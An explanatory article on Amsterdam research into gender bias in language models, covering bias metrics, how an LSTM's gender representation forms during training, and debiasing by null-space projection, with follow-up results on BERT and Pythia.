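# Gender bias in language models: the work of Jelle Zuidema and Oskar van der Wal

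## The two papers and the problem they address

Gender bias in a language model is a tendency to associate gender-neutral words, such as the names of occupations, with men or women. Language models learn by predicting words in large collections of text. If "doctor" often appears near "he" in that text and "nurse" near "she", the model picks up the association, as the University of Amsterdam explains in *Can we stop ChatGPT from spreading bias* (2026). Translation programs and chatbots that use the model can then pass the association on to their users. Researchers have been trying to measure and remove such bias for about a decade, but they still disagree about what their measurements mean.

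Two papers from Amsterdam address that argument in different ways. For *The Birth of Bias* (2022), Oskar van der Wal, Jaap Jumelet, Katrin Schulz and Willem Zuidema trained their own small language model and tracked its gender bias throughout training. The second paper, *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2024), concerns natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In it, Van der Wal, Dominik Bachmann, Alina Leidinger, Leendert van Maanen, Zuidema and Schulz used psychometrics, the part of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly, to examine when a bias score can be trusted.

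### Who did what

Zuidema publishes as Willem, but the staff page at the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation gives the first name as Jelle. Zuidema is an associate professor there and directs a lab on cognition, language and computation. In 2016 Zuidema helped introduce "diagnostic classification", which means training a simple classifier on the numbers inside a neural network to find out what information they hold. The 2022 study uses this kind of method throughout.

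Neither paper is mainly Zuidema's work. Van der Wal was a doctoral student at the time, supervised by Zuidema and Schulz. He defended his thesis, *Taking a Step Back*, on 29 April 2026, and writes in it that he did most of the analyses, methodology and writing for the 2022 study. He and Bachmann were joint first authors of the 2024 paper. Van der Wal credits the senior researchers, two on the first paper and three on the second, with "high-level guidance". This is his own account, in a thesis that had to show what he had contributed, but the order of names on both papers is consistent with it. Bachmann and Van Maanen worked in experimental psychology at Utrecht University, which partly explains the use of psychometrics.

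Van der Wal presented *The Birth of Bias* in Seattle on 15 July 2022, according to Zuidema's announcement of the talk, at a workshop on gender bias attached to NAACL, a large computational linguistics conference. The workshop's proceedings include only one page of the study, number 75. The full study is on the preprint server arXiv, and an extended version forms a chapter of the thesis. The second paper fills pages 1 to 40 of volume 79 of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), dated January 2024. A first version went online in November 2022 under a more urgent title, *Undesirable biases in NLP: Averting a crisis of measurement*. This was only four months after the Seattle talk, so the second paper is closer to a companion of the first than to a later correction.

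### Inside a language model

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely, given the text around or before them. It starts with random numbers. During training, it predicts a word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its next guess. After millions of such steps, the numbers reflect much about how people use words, including stereotypes.

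A computer cannot calculate with words, so the model's first layer is a table that holds a list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. This list is the word's input embedding, and each position in it is a unit. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so we can picture them as points in a space where "nurse" lies close to "hospital". The input embedding of "nurse" is the same in every sentence, because only the later layers take the surrounding words into account.

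Those later layers differ between designs. The 2022 study used an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. At each word, parts of the network called gates control how much of the old summary to drop, what to add and what to pass on. LSTMs have since been replaced by transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, which draw directly on many positions in the text at once instead of relying on a running summary. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues knew that their model was small and its design old, but they had all its training text and could inspect it at any stage of training.

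An epoch is one full pass through the training text, and the Amsterdam model was trained for 40 epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. The group saved checkpoints more often during the first epoch because a model's behaviour changes fastest then.

### What counts as bias, and what counts as harm

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues define bias as "a systematic deviation in behaviour from a norm". The behaviour is how strongly the model associates an occupation with one gender rather than the other, and the norm is that the two associations should be equal. By this definition, a model that links "carpenter" more strongly to men than to women is biased even if this harms no one. They treat gender as a single scale from female to male because existing measuring tools do, and call this an unfortunate simplification.

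Whether a model counts as biased depends on the choice of norm. In the US labour statistics that bias researchers often use, about 90% of nurses are women. A model whose associations matched those figures would still count as biased, though one could object that it is merely accurate. Van der Wal answers in the thesis that training text is a skewed sample of the world that heavily overrepresents some voices, and that a widely used model also helps shape what people consider normal. This answer is convincing for a translation program, which has to choose a pronoun for one particular nurse, but less so when someone wants to know about nurses in general. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues make a similar concession in the 2024 paper, where they say that a system for detecting heart conditions may need to take a patient's sex into account, and that a difference in treatment is then desirable.

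Whether a bias does harm therefore depends on how people use the model. Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, as when a program that screens job applications rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group. For example, Hungarian has one pronoun, "ő", for both "he" and "she". In an example from Van der Wal's thesis, translation software turns "Ő nővér" into "She is a nurse" and "Ő vezérigazgató" into "He is a CEO". Nobody loses a job over one such translation, but the concern is that millions of them have a cumulative effect.

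### How researchers measure bias

Many of the early measures use embeddings. A researcher takes clearly gendered words, such as man and woman or son and daughter, and finds the line through the embedding space that best separates the female words from the male ones, called the gender direction. Every other word is then scored by its position along this line, with the side indicating the gender and the distance from the middle indicating the strength of the association. The Amsterdam group applied this method to BERTje, a Dutch language model, and published the result on its project site in Bias Barometer's *How do I know if my language model is gender-biased?*. The five occupation terms furthest towards the female end included the Dutch words for nurse and beauty specialist, while the five at the male end included those for engineer and construction worker.

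The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a closely related measure that doesn't use the line. For each word on a list of, say, career terms, one takes its average similarity to a set of male words and subtracts its average similarity to a set of female words, then does the same for a list of family terms. The WEAT score is the difference between the two lists' average results, scaled by the spread of the results.

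Sentence sets such as *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) test how a model treats whole sentences. Nangia and colleagues paid crowd workers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, the first sentence describes an important discovery as "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other has "male" instead of "female". The set has 1,508 pairs on nine kinds of bias, 262 of them on gender. Because "John" is a more common name than "Shaniqua", comparing the probabilities of two whole sentences would partly measure how common the names are. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave the differing words in place, hide the shared words one by one, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. The final score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped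 sentence gets the higher total. An unbiased model should score 50. Three widely used models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 60.5, 64.1 and 67.0.

WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, is closer to a practical task, that of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" refers to the physician, as would "her" in its place. The 3,160 sentences use 40 occupations, and the stereotypical gender for each comes from labour statistics. A system passes if it does equally well whether or not the pronoun fits the stereotype. On the harder type of sentence, the best neural system of 2018 had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, of 76.0 where the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 49.4 where it did not. Zhao and colleagues warn that although failing shows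 that a system is biased, passing does not show that it is free of bias, which is true of most tests of this sort.

In their own study, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues used STS-B, a set based on similarity between sentences. A sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" is compared with versions that replace "janitor" with "man" or "woman". In an illustration from Bias Barometer, the janitor sentence has a similarity of 0.75 to the sentence about the man and 0.54 to the one about the woman, a male bias of 0.21.

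Chatbots can be tested more directly, by prompting. A researcher gives the model an item from a dataset such as CrowS-Pairs with a plain-language instruction, for instance "Which sentence better reflects reality?" Often this is the only method available, because many companies keep the insides of their models hidden. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues regret this, partly because nobody outside the company can be sure that the model behind the interface has not changed.

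### Why the measurements came into doubt

Measuring bias in embeddings takes little effort, and for years researchers hoped it was enough. If the bias is in the embeddings, removing it there should help every application that uses them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier work that had confirmed this, and tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

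They trained English and Spanish word embeddings with two standard programs, word2vec and fastText, and measured their bias with WEAT. They then used the embeddings in a pronoun resolver for English, which they tested on WinoBias, and in hate speech detectors for both languages. They raised and lowered the bias, either by removing some of certain sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart in the embeddings after training. After each change, they measured both the embeddings and the application again. Across hundreds of trained models, the two scores should have risen and fallen together.

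Bias scores for word embeddings mostly did not correlate with bias in applications. In pronoun resolution, the correlation was moderate for word2vec embeddings and absent for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the two ways of changing the bias produced opposite trends in one of the two performance measures, and these cancelled out. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised the field to stop relying on such scores and to test applications directly.

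Their experiments covered static embeddings, which are tables of word vectors without a language model around them. They argued that if the link fails in such a simple case, extra layers are unlikely to restore it. That is plausible but a guess, and Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues point to this gap when they explain why their own results differ.

Later work has narrowed the finding without overturning it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reran the comparison with word lists drawn from the application tests themselves. The correlation with WinoBias became moderate to high, but there was still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) similarly found that a strong correlation from an earlier study vanished (r² = 0.025) when the internal measurement used a different set of sentences from the application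 test. At best, an internal score predicts bias in an application when both use the same words or sentences, and even then not always. The literature review in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still lists the problem that an internal score can change while the behaviour that matters does not.

A more basic complaint was that researchers seldom said what they were measuring. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that papers used "racial bias" to mean the position of names in an embedding space, sentiment scores that shift with the names in a sentence, and filters that rate African-American English as more offensive. These are different faults that hurt different people. About 16% of the papers gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent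 ethical concern, often treating bias as a matter of system performance. Thirty papers were motivated by allocative harms, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

The 2022 definition only partly meets that standard, because it names the behaviour and the norm but leaves the harm to be judged case by case. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues agree with the critics that one can judge harm only where a system affects people. They still want to measure bias inside models, for two reasons. A general-purpose model is used in many applications, and finding no bias in one tells us little about the next. Nobody can reliably fix a fault without knowing its cause, either. This reasoning holds only if what researchers measure inside a model drives its behaviour, which the 2022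 study tested on one small LSTM, and if the score captures bias, which is the subject of the 2024 paper.

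## How one language model came to associate occupations with gender

Van der Wal and colleagues took the set-up for their LSTM from Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), who had used it in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* to test whether networks learn which verb form goes with which noun.

The training text is about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. The vocabulary holds the 50,000 most frequent words, and a single "unknown" symbol replaces all others. Gulordava and colleagues had also shuffled the order of the sentences, so a model trained on the text can connect "nurse" with a "she" in the same sentence, but not with one in the next sentence of the original article.

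Language models often have two tables of word vectors, one for reading words and another for predicting them. Van der Wal and colleagues used one table for both, so they had only one set of embeddings to study, with 650 units per word. Performance stayed comparable. They trained the model three times, each with a different random seed and therefore different starting values. Each run lasted 40 epochs and covered about 3.6 billion words, counting repeats. Three runs are few, and the group says robustness to the random start still needs to be checked.

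### One unit for gender

Van der Wal and colleagues think of gender bias as an extension of the concept of gender to words that should not have a gender. They therefore began with 82 pairs of gendered words, such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter", counting capitalised and plural forms separately. At every checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 80% of the words and tested it on the rest.

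A linear classifier multiplies the word's number in each unit by a weight for that unit and adds up the results. It labels the word as one gender if the total is above a cut-off and as the other if it is below. The cut-off corresponds to a boundary through the embedding space, and the further a word lies from it, the more clearly its embedding marks the word as male or female. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

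With all 650 units, accuracy reached about 85% by the end of epoch 1 and settled at around 93% after three epochs. The group also trained one classifier on a single unit, which they call the gender unit, and another on the remaining 649. The first classifier initially did no better than guessing, but its accuracy rose steadily to about 90% after four epochs. The second initially did as well as with the full set, then slowly lost accuracy during epoch 1, and the first overtook it in epoch 2. By then, the gender unit held most of the model's information about gender, although some remained in the other units.

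The gap between 93% and 90% means little. Each run tests a fifth of the 164 words, about 33, so three percentage points amount to one word. The test may also be too easy, because "mother", "Mother" and "mothers" probably have similar embeddings and could end up in both the training and test sets. But neither problem can explain why a unit that started at 50% ended at 90%.

Van der Wal and colleagues divide this development into three phases:

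- **Formation**, roughly the first 30% of epoch 1. Different units took turns as the best indicator of gender, and none of them was the eventual gender unit.
- **Consolidation**, from about 30% of epoch 1. The gender unit no longer changed, and the model gradually reorganised its embeddings around it.
- **Specialisation**, after about three epochs. The gender signal grew stronger.

It is unclear where consolidation ends. In 2022 the group defined the phase without an end point, but later in the same paper they treated it as ending with epoch 1. In the thesis, Van der Wal places consolidation between 30% and 100% of epoch 1 and starts specialisation after epoch 3, which leaves epochs 2 and 3 without a phase. The gap is awkward because the gender unit overtook the others in epoch 2. Van der Wal acknowledges that the group identified the phases by judgement, and mentions statistical methods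 for drawing the boundaries more systematically.

### Female as the marked case

The gender unit mainly separates female words from all other words. Van der Wal and colleagues found this by measuring how far each word lay from the boundary, both for the gender unit alone and for the other units together. "Her" and "she" were the first words to stand out in the gender unit, followed by "herself" and "women". Male words stood out mostly in the other units, so the information marking a word as male is much more spread out.

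Two members of the group had already found a similar imbalance in what such a model predicts. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) examined the network that Gulordava and colleagues had trained. They split each prediction into the contributions of particular words and of the network's intercepts, which are fixed numbers added regardless of the text. They used 500 test sentences for each combination of genders, similar to "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him", and compared how strongly the network predicted "he" and "she" at the pronoun's position.

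After two male characters, the network always preferred "he", and after two female characters, it preferred "she" in 98.8% of cases. Jumelet and colleagues then replaced the characters with occupations that have a stereotypical gender. Even when both occupations were stereotypically female, the network preferred "he" 84.6% of the time. They concluded that the network defaults to masculine and prefers "she" only when given enough explicit evidence.

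Part of this default lies in the intercepts of the final layer, which are 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". All else being equal, that difference makes "he" about five times as likely. The default may reflect word frequency, since "he" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text. However, the default is not always the more frequent form. The network also treated singular verbs as the default, even though the plural forms of the tested verbs were over five times as common.

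Van der Wal and colleagues connect this result with the gender unit. If a model defaults to "he" unless something points to "she", it needs a signal for female words, and a single unit can provide one. The explanation is plausible, but the group did not test it directly. The 2019 network came from a different training run and had separate tables for reading and predicting words.

### Two ways to score an occupation

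The group then studied 54 occupation words. To calculate input embedding bias, they first found the gender direction with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that makes the gap between two groups as wide as possible. They trained it on nine male words (man, boy, he, father, son, male, his, himself, John) and their nine female counterparts. They left out "guy" and "gal", which earlier studies had included, after seeing that the results were better without them. They suspected that rare words distort the measure.

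The gender direction, *g*, is at right angles to the boundary that the classifier finds. The bias of a word with embedding *w* is its projection onto that direction:

bias(*w*) = *g*₁*w*₁ + *g*₂*w*₂ + … + *g*₆₅₀*w*₆₅₀

Suppose, using invented numbers, that embeddings had only three units and that the gender direction were (0.8, 0.6, 0). If the embedding of "nurse" were (−1.5, 0.5, 2.0), its bias would be 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 2.0 = −0.9. If the embedding of "engineer" were (0.5, 0.5, −1.0), its bias would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1.0) = 0.7. A negative score means a female association and a positive score a male one. The third unit does not affect the score because its weight in the gender direction is 0.

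The STS-B bias measure uses whole sentences. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) adapted this measure from a standard test of how similar two sentences are in meaning. They collected 276 sentences that begin with "A man" or "A woman", leaving out those with several gendered words, and used them as templates for occupations.

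Webster and colleagues gave their models extra training in judging similarity. Van der Wal and colleagues skipped this step, because an additional trained component would have made it harder to relate the scores to the embeddings. They took the LSTM's last hidden state, which is its running summary of the sentence, and compared the summaries by cosine similarity. This equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. For an occupation *o*, the bias is the average over all templates *t*:

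bias(*o*) = (1/276) × Σ [similarity(*t*(*o*), *t*(man)) − similarity(*t*(*o*), *t*(woman))]

The slides for *The learning dynamics of bias in language models*, a talk on the project by Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, include a made-up example in which the sentence about a walking nurse has a similarity of 0.2 to the one about a man and 0.6 to the one about a woman. The difference is −0.4, towards "woman". If there were only one other template, and it gave 0.5 for both, the bias of "nurse" would be the average of −0.4 and 0, or −0.2.

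### How the scores changed during training

The average size of the input embedding bias grew fastest in the first half of epoch 1 and levelled off over the last 20 epochs. STS-B bias rose very quickly in the first few batches, the small portions of text processed between updates to the model's parameters. It stayed roughly level from the second half of epoch 1 onwards.

That level was around 0.3 according to the 2022 paper, but Van der Wal puts it at around 0.01 in the thesis. He writes that the thesis adds analyses and revises the graphs, but he doesn't explain why this number changed. A difference of 0.3 in cosine similarity would be large, while 0.01 is very small. The lower figure fits the thesis's graphs of individual occupations, where the scores lie within about 0.04 of zero.

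An average cannot show whether the two measures pick out the same occupations, so in the thesis Van der Wal compared how they rank the words, using Spearman correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.09 at about 30% of epoch 1, 0.53 at the end of that epoch, and 0.48 at epoch 40. The 2022 paper gave 0.60 for epoch 40, without naming the type of correlation.

Both averages rose early in epoch 1, but the two measures at first ranked the occupations almost independently. Their rankings agreed moderately only later, when the averages no longer moved together. Van der Wal calls the embedding scores "fairly predictive" of the sentence scores. That is generous, because the correlation of 0.48 means that one ranking accounts for just under a quarter of the variation in the other.

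The measures also differ in gender balance, with input embedding bias leaning heavily towards the female side and STS-B bias showing no obvious tilt. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the STS-B task masks an underlying imbalance. In the thesis, Van der Wal adds that the measures may be biased in different ways, which could affect their validity.

The model developed a gender bias for some occupations much earlier than for others. "Nurse" and "receptionist" both ended up with a strong female bias, but the bias for "nurse" appeared sooner. The training text contains "nurse" 783 times and "receptionist" only 66 times. By 30% of epoch 1, the model would have processed "nurse" about 235 times and "receptionist" about 20 times. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that such differences in the data explain the delay. However, "nurse" also had a stronger statistical association with female words,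 so it is unclear from this pair whether frequency or association made the difference.

For the talk, Van der Wal and colleagues also examined the model's predictions more directly, using a method called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word in a sentence contributed to the prediction of "he" or "she". They used sentences such as "The nurse lost her keys, because …", varying the occupation and replacing "her" with "his" or "the". "Nurse" had a stronger effect than "janitor", and it contributed strongly when nothing else in the sentence indicated a gender. This pattern resembled the bias in the two words' embeddings. The comparison covers only two occupations, so it is more an illustration than a test, but unlike STS-B it concerns the words the model would actually produce.

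### What in the text predicts the bias

To relate the bias to the training text, Van der Wal and colleagues counted how often each occupation occurred and how often it appeared near gendered words. A raw count of shared appearances would be misleading, since common words appear near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

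PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))]

Here *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the probabilities of the two words, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding them together. The group counted two words as together if they appeared within the same 35 words, which is also how far back the model's corrections reached during training. For *y*, they used the nine male or nine female words from the support vector machine.

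Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chance would place "nurse" near a female word 20 times and near a male word 60 times. If the actual counts were 80 and 30, the female PMI would be log(80/20) = 1.39 and the male PMI log(30/60) = −0.69, using natural logarithms. Subtracting the female value from the male one gives −2.08, which indicates a female association. The frequency of "nurse" cancels out, so the difference reflects only which words appear near it.

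The group first compared these counts with US labour statistics, without involving the model. In those statistics, the share of women ranges from 0.7% for plumbers to 97.5% for pathologists. The list is a rough measure, since doctors, physicians and surgeons all have the same figure, 37.9%, and pathologists oddly rank above secretaries and nurses.

| Feature of the training text | Correlation with labour statistics (Pearson) |
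|---|---|
| Frequency of the occupation word | 0.11 |
| PMI with male words | 0.12 |
| PMI with female words | −0.23 |
| Male PMI minus female PMI | 0.33 |

Female words near an occupation thus indicate the gender of its workers slightly better than male words do. Van der Wal and colleagues relate this to the use of male words for people in general, whereas female words usually refer only to women. But with only 54 occupations, a correlation must exceed about 0.27 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the combined measure's correlation does, and even by that measure, Wikipedia's word patterns reflect the labour market only loosely.

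They then correlated the same features with the model's input embedding bias at each checkpoint. During the formation phase, the frequency of an occupation word was the best predictor of its bias score, and the other correlations were low. In the consolidation phase, frequency became less important and the correlation with the labour statistics grew. It reached about 0.4 by the end of that phase in the 2022 paper, which used Pearson correlation, and about 0.5 in the thesis, which used Spearman. In both, it stayed near that level for the rest of training.

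The model never had access to labour statistics, so it must have picked up this pattern from the text. The correlation between its bias and those statistics grew fastest around when the difference between an occupation's PMI with male words and with female words became a better predictor of bias than its PMI with male words alone. This suggests that the model was learning which gender an occupation appears with more often, but Van der Wal and colleagues say they do not know which property of the text was responsible.

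They also believe that the model draws on much more than these simple counts. Its scores matched the labour statistics somewhat better than the best count did, at about 0.4 against 0.33 in the 2022 figures, but with 54 words that gap is too small to prove this. A stronger reason to believe it is that an LSTM can also learn from word order and from the other words in a sentence, which PMI ignores.

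## Whether the gender representation causes the bias, and whether other models show the same

The results so far are correlations, so an occupation's position on the gender direction might not cause the bias in whole sentences. To test whether it does, Van der Wal and colleagues removed gender information from the LSTM's embeddings and measured the bias in whole sentences again.

### How the removal works

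They used iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. It begins by finding a gender direction, *g*, with a linear classifier. The null space is the set of points that score zero on that direction. With two units per word this is a line, and with 650 it is a space of 649 dimensions. Projection moves each word to the nearest point in the null space:

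*w*′ = *w* − [(*g* · *w*) / (*g* · *g*)] *g*

Here *g* · *w* is the same sum of products as the input embedding bias, and *g* · *g* is the squared length of the gender direction. If that length is 1, the formula subtracts the gender direction multiplied by the word's bias score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that words had only two units and that *g* were (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1:

| Word | Before | Bias score | After |
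|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| woman | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| man | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) |

The score of "nurse" is −1, so the projection adds (0.6, 0.8) to its embedding. Afterwards all three words score zero.

With 650 units, one projection is rarely enough, because a new classifier can usually still separate the words better than chance along another direction. The method therefore trains a new classifier on the projected embeddings, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than chance. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, and each projection removes one dimension, so three rounds leave 647 of the 650.

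Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "she" and "he", left it at 80.7%.

### What happened to the LSTM

Van der Wal and colleagues ran ten rounds of projection on the model from epoch 1 and ten on the model from epoch 40, measuring STS-B bias and perplexity after each round. They also compared the similarities among occupation words and gendered words before and after, to see whether the projection had disturbed the embedding space.

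STS-B bias fell, and the other two measures barely changed for the first three rounds. From the fourth round, the model predicted text less well. The group calls three rounds a "sweet spot" for their set-up. Removal also worked much better at epoch 40 than at epoch 1. The average bias was higher at epoch 40 before the projections but lower after them. The group attributes this to the gender unit, since information concentrated in one place should be easier to remove.

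It is unclear how far the bias fell. The 2022 paper's figure for the bias remaining at epoch 40, just above 0.01, is about the level Van der Wal gives in the thesis *before* any removal. He leaves the 2022 figure out of the thesis and doesn't give a new one.

The group then looked separately at four occupations with a female bias (receptionist, nurse, librarian and therapist) and four with a male bias (mechanic, engineer, scientist and architect). In the embeddings, one round greatly reduced the female bias but increased the average male bias. They explained this by the gender unit, which mainly marks female words. But in the STS-B task, one round mainly reduced the male bias, and it took more than two rounds to reduce both. They had "no satisfying explanation" for this, either in 2022 or in the thesis. They warn that someone who debiases a model without checking both male and female bias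 could introduce a new bias.

### Does this establish a cause?

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the gender representation in the embeddings has a causal effect on the bias in sentences. The argument needs four premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. Projection takes gender information out of the embeddings.
2. In the first three rounds, it takes out little else.
3. STS-B bias falls as a result.
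4. A fall in STS-B bias means that the model associates occupations less strongly with a gender.

The score fell, but the group did not remove random directions for comparison, so removing other directions might have lowered it too. The difference between the two epochs partly makes up for this. The same procedure had less effect when gender information was more spread out, as expected if that information affected the score.

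It is less certain that projection leaves everything else alone. Perplexity is an average over all words, and occupations and gendered words are a small share of any text, so damage to them could go unnoticed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) criticised *Null It Out* on this point. It compared that method's 35 rounds of projection with a single, better-aimed one, which hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. Van der Wal now points to a newer method, LEACE, which removes a concept with fewer side effects, and thinks it might have produced a stronger result.

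The unstated premise is the weakest. The group projected *all* word embeddings, including those of "man" and "woman", which STS-B compares with every occupation. In the two-unit example, "man" and "woman" end up at the same point, so every occupation is equally similar to both and its bias is zero. This would be true even if "nurse" had stayed at (1, −2) and kept its female association. The score can therefore fall because the model no longer distinguishes "man" from "woman", even if its stereotypes about nurses remain.

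In the real model, one projection would not make the two words identical, and the LSTM also processes the rest of the sentence. But the effect should be in the same direction, and it might explain part of the puzzle about male bias. If "woman" has a strong female signal and "man" has no equally concentrated male one, removing the signal brings "woman" closer to unmarked words such as "engineer". The male bias of "engineer" would then shrink even though "engineer" had hardly moved. This is only a conjecture, and it does not explain why the female bias persisted.

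A simple control would be to project only the occupation words, leave "man" and "woman" unchanged, and measure the STS-B score again. Testing whether the model predicts "he" or "she" after an occupation would be closer to actual use, but it needs a similar control because the LSTM uses the same embedding table to read and predict words. Projecting the whole table therefore also changes how the model predicts the pronouns. The experiment shows that gender information in the embeddings affects the STS-B score, but not how much of the effect comes from the occupations.

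### Can debiasing merely hide the bias?

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had raised a related objection in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They examined two earlier methods for removing a gender direction from word embeddings. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups by their embeddings alone. The groups matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time for one method and 85.6% for the other, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. They concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias, and that a program screening CVs could still learn it from the remaining pattern.

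*Null It Out*, which has Gonen and Goldberg among its authors, is partly a reply. After 35 rounds, a measure of the overlap between the two groups and gender fell from 100% to 0.31%. Associations between men's or women's names and career, maths or science words were no longer statistically significant. But a small neural network, which is not restricted to straight boundaries, could still recover a word's original gender bias with 85% accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of biased words among its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the remaining correlation need not be a fault, since "chemist" may count as male because it is close to other scientific professions.

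An LSTM is not restricted to linear boundaries either, so it might use the gender information that remains. The Amsterdam group recommended three rounds of projection, not 35, and did not report these tests. The similarities among occupation and gendered words barely changed in three rounds, which suggests that the projection did little damage to the model, but Gonen and Goldberg found hidden bias in similarities that had stayed unchanged in the same way.

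### BERT and Pythia

In the thesis, Van der Wal repeats some of the experiments on two transformers. One is BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Van der Wal uses five versions of it, each trained from a different random start. The other is the 70-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), including Van der Wal, released these models in *Pythia* with their training data and 154 checkpoints each.

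Neither transformer has a gender unit, meaning a single embedding unit that identifies gender better than all the others combined. A classifier needs up to 10% of the embedding weights to reach high accuracy, which is up to about 51 of the 512 units per word in Pythia-70M. Van der Wal concludes that gender is still represented locally, but less so than in the LSTM. "Locally" is a loose description of 51 units, although they are a minority.

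This result may also contradict a 2022 prediction by Van der Wal and colleagues. They thought that large models had probably gone far into the specialisation phase for gender, because they are trained on so many gendered words. BERT and Pythia processed about 262 and 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), over 70 times as many as the LSTM's 3.6 billion. Yet if specialisation means concentrating gender in one unit, neither model had reached it.

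The correlation between input embedding bias and STS-B bias also developed differently:

| Model | Early in training | Later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.09 (at 0.75%) | 0.53 (at 2.5%) | 0.48 |
| BERT | 0.55 (at 1%) | 0.46 (at 10%) | 0.34 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.27 (at 0.7%) | 0.58 (at 9.8%) | 0.57 |

In BERT, bias in the embeddings became a worse predictor of bias in the sentences as training went on. Van der Wal suggests that this may be because BERT processes text in both directions. With only 54 occupations, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The starting points also differ. BERT was first measured at 1% of its training, when it had already seen 2.6 billion tokens, so anything like the LSTM's first phase would have been over before then.

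Projection also lowered STS-B bias in the transformers, but by less. It seemed to work best at whichever stage gender was most concentrated, and it again affected male and female bias unequally. This supports the idea that concentration makes removal easier, but the objection about "man" and "woman" applies here too.

Van der Wal warns against comparing the models directly, because they differ in size, training text, vocabulary and the method of scoring sentence similarity. Pythia also has separate tables for reading and predicting words. The LSTM uses one table for both, so that table also had to help choose between "he" and "she", which may have encouraged a dedicated gender unit. Nobody has yet trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text to test whether the LSTM's design is responsible for the unit.

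### Other training runs and altered training text

Three runs of one LSTM could not show how much the results depend on the random start. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), again including Zuidema, studied this in transformers in *PolyPythias*. They added 45 training runs to the existing Pythia models, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

Between training steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a woman, and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also rose around then, but less sharply. This is consistent with distinct phases and a masculine default. The general course of training was very similar across the 50 runs, with only two clear outliers, but the bias scores varied widely. The group suspects that this variation comes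 from unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models, but did not test this. They also did not look for gender units, so it is unknown whether that finding is stable across runs.

*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025), an independent study of Pythia by Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple, also found that biases can emerge suddenly. It reported that they do not always follow a model's general performance. During training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model became more accurate and confident at predicting "male" than "female". Stopping training earlier would have made the model 92.5% fairer by the study's measure, but 1.7% less accurate on a test of word prediction.

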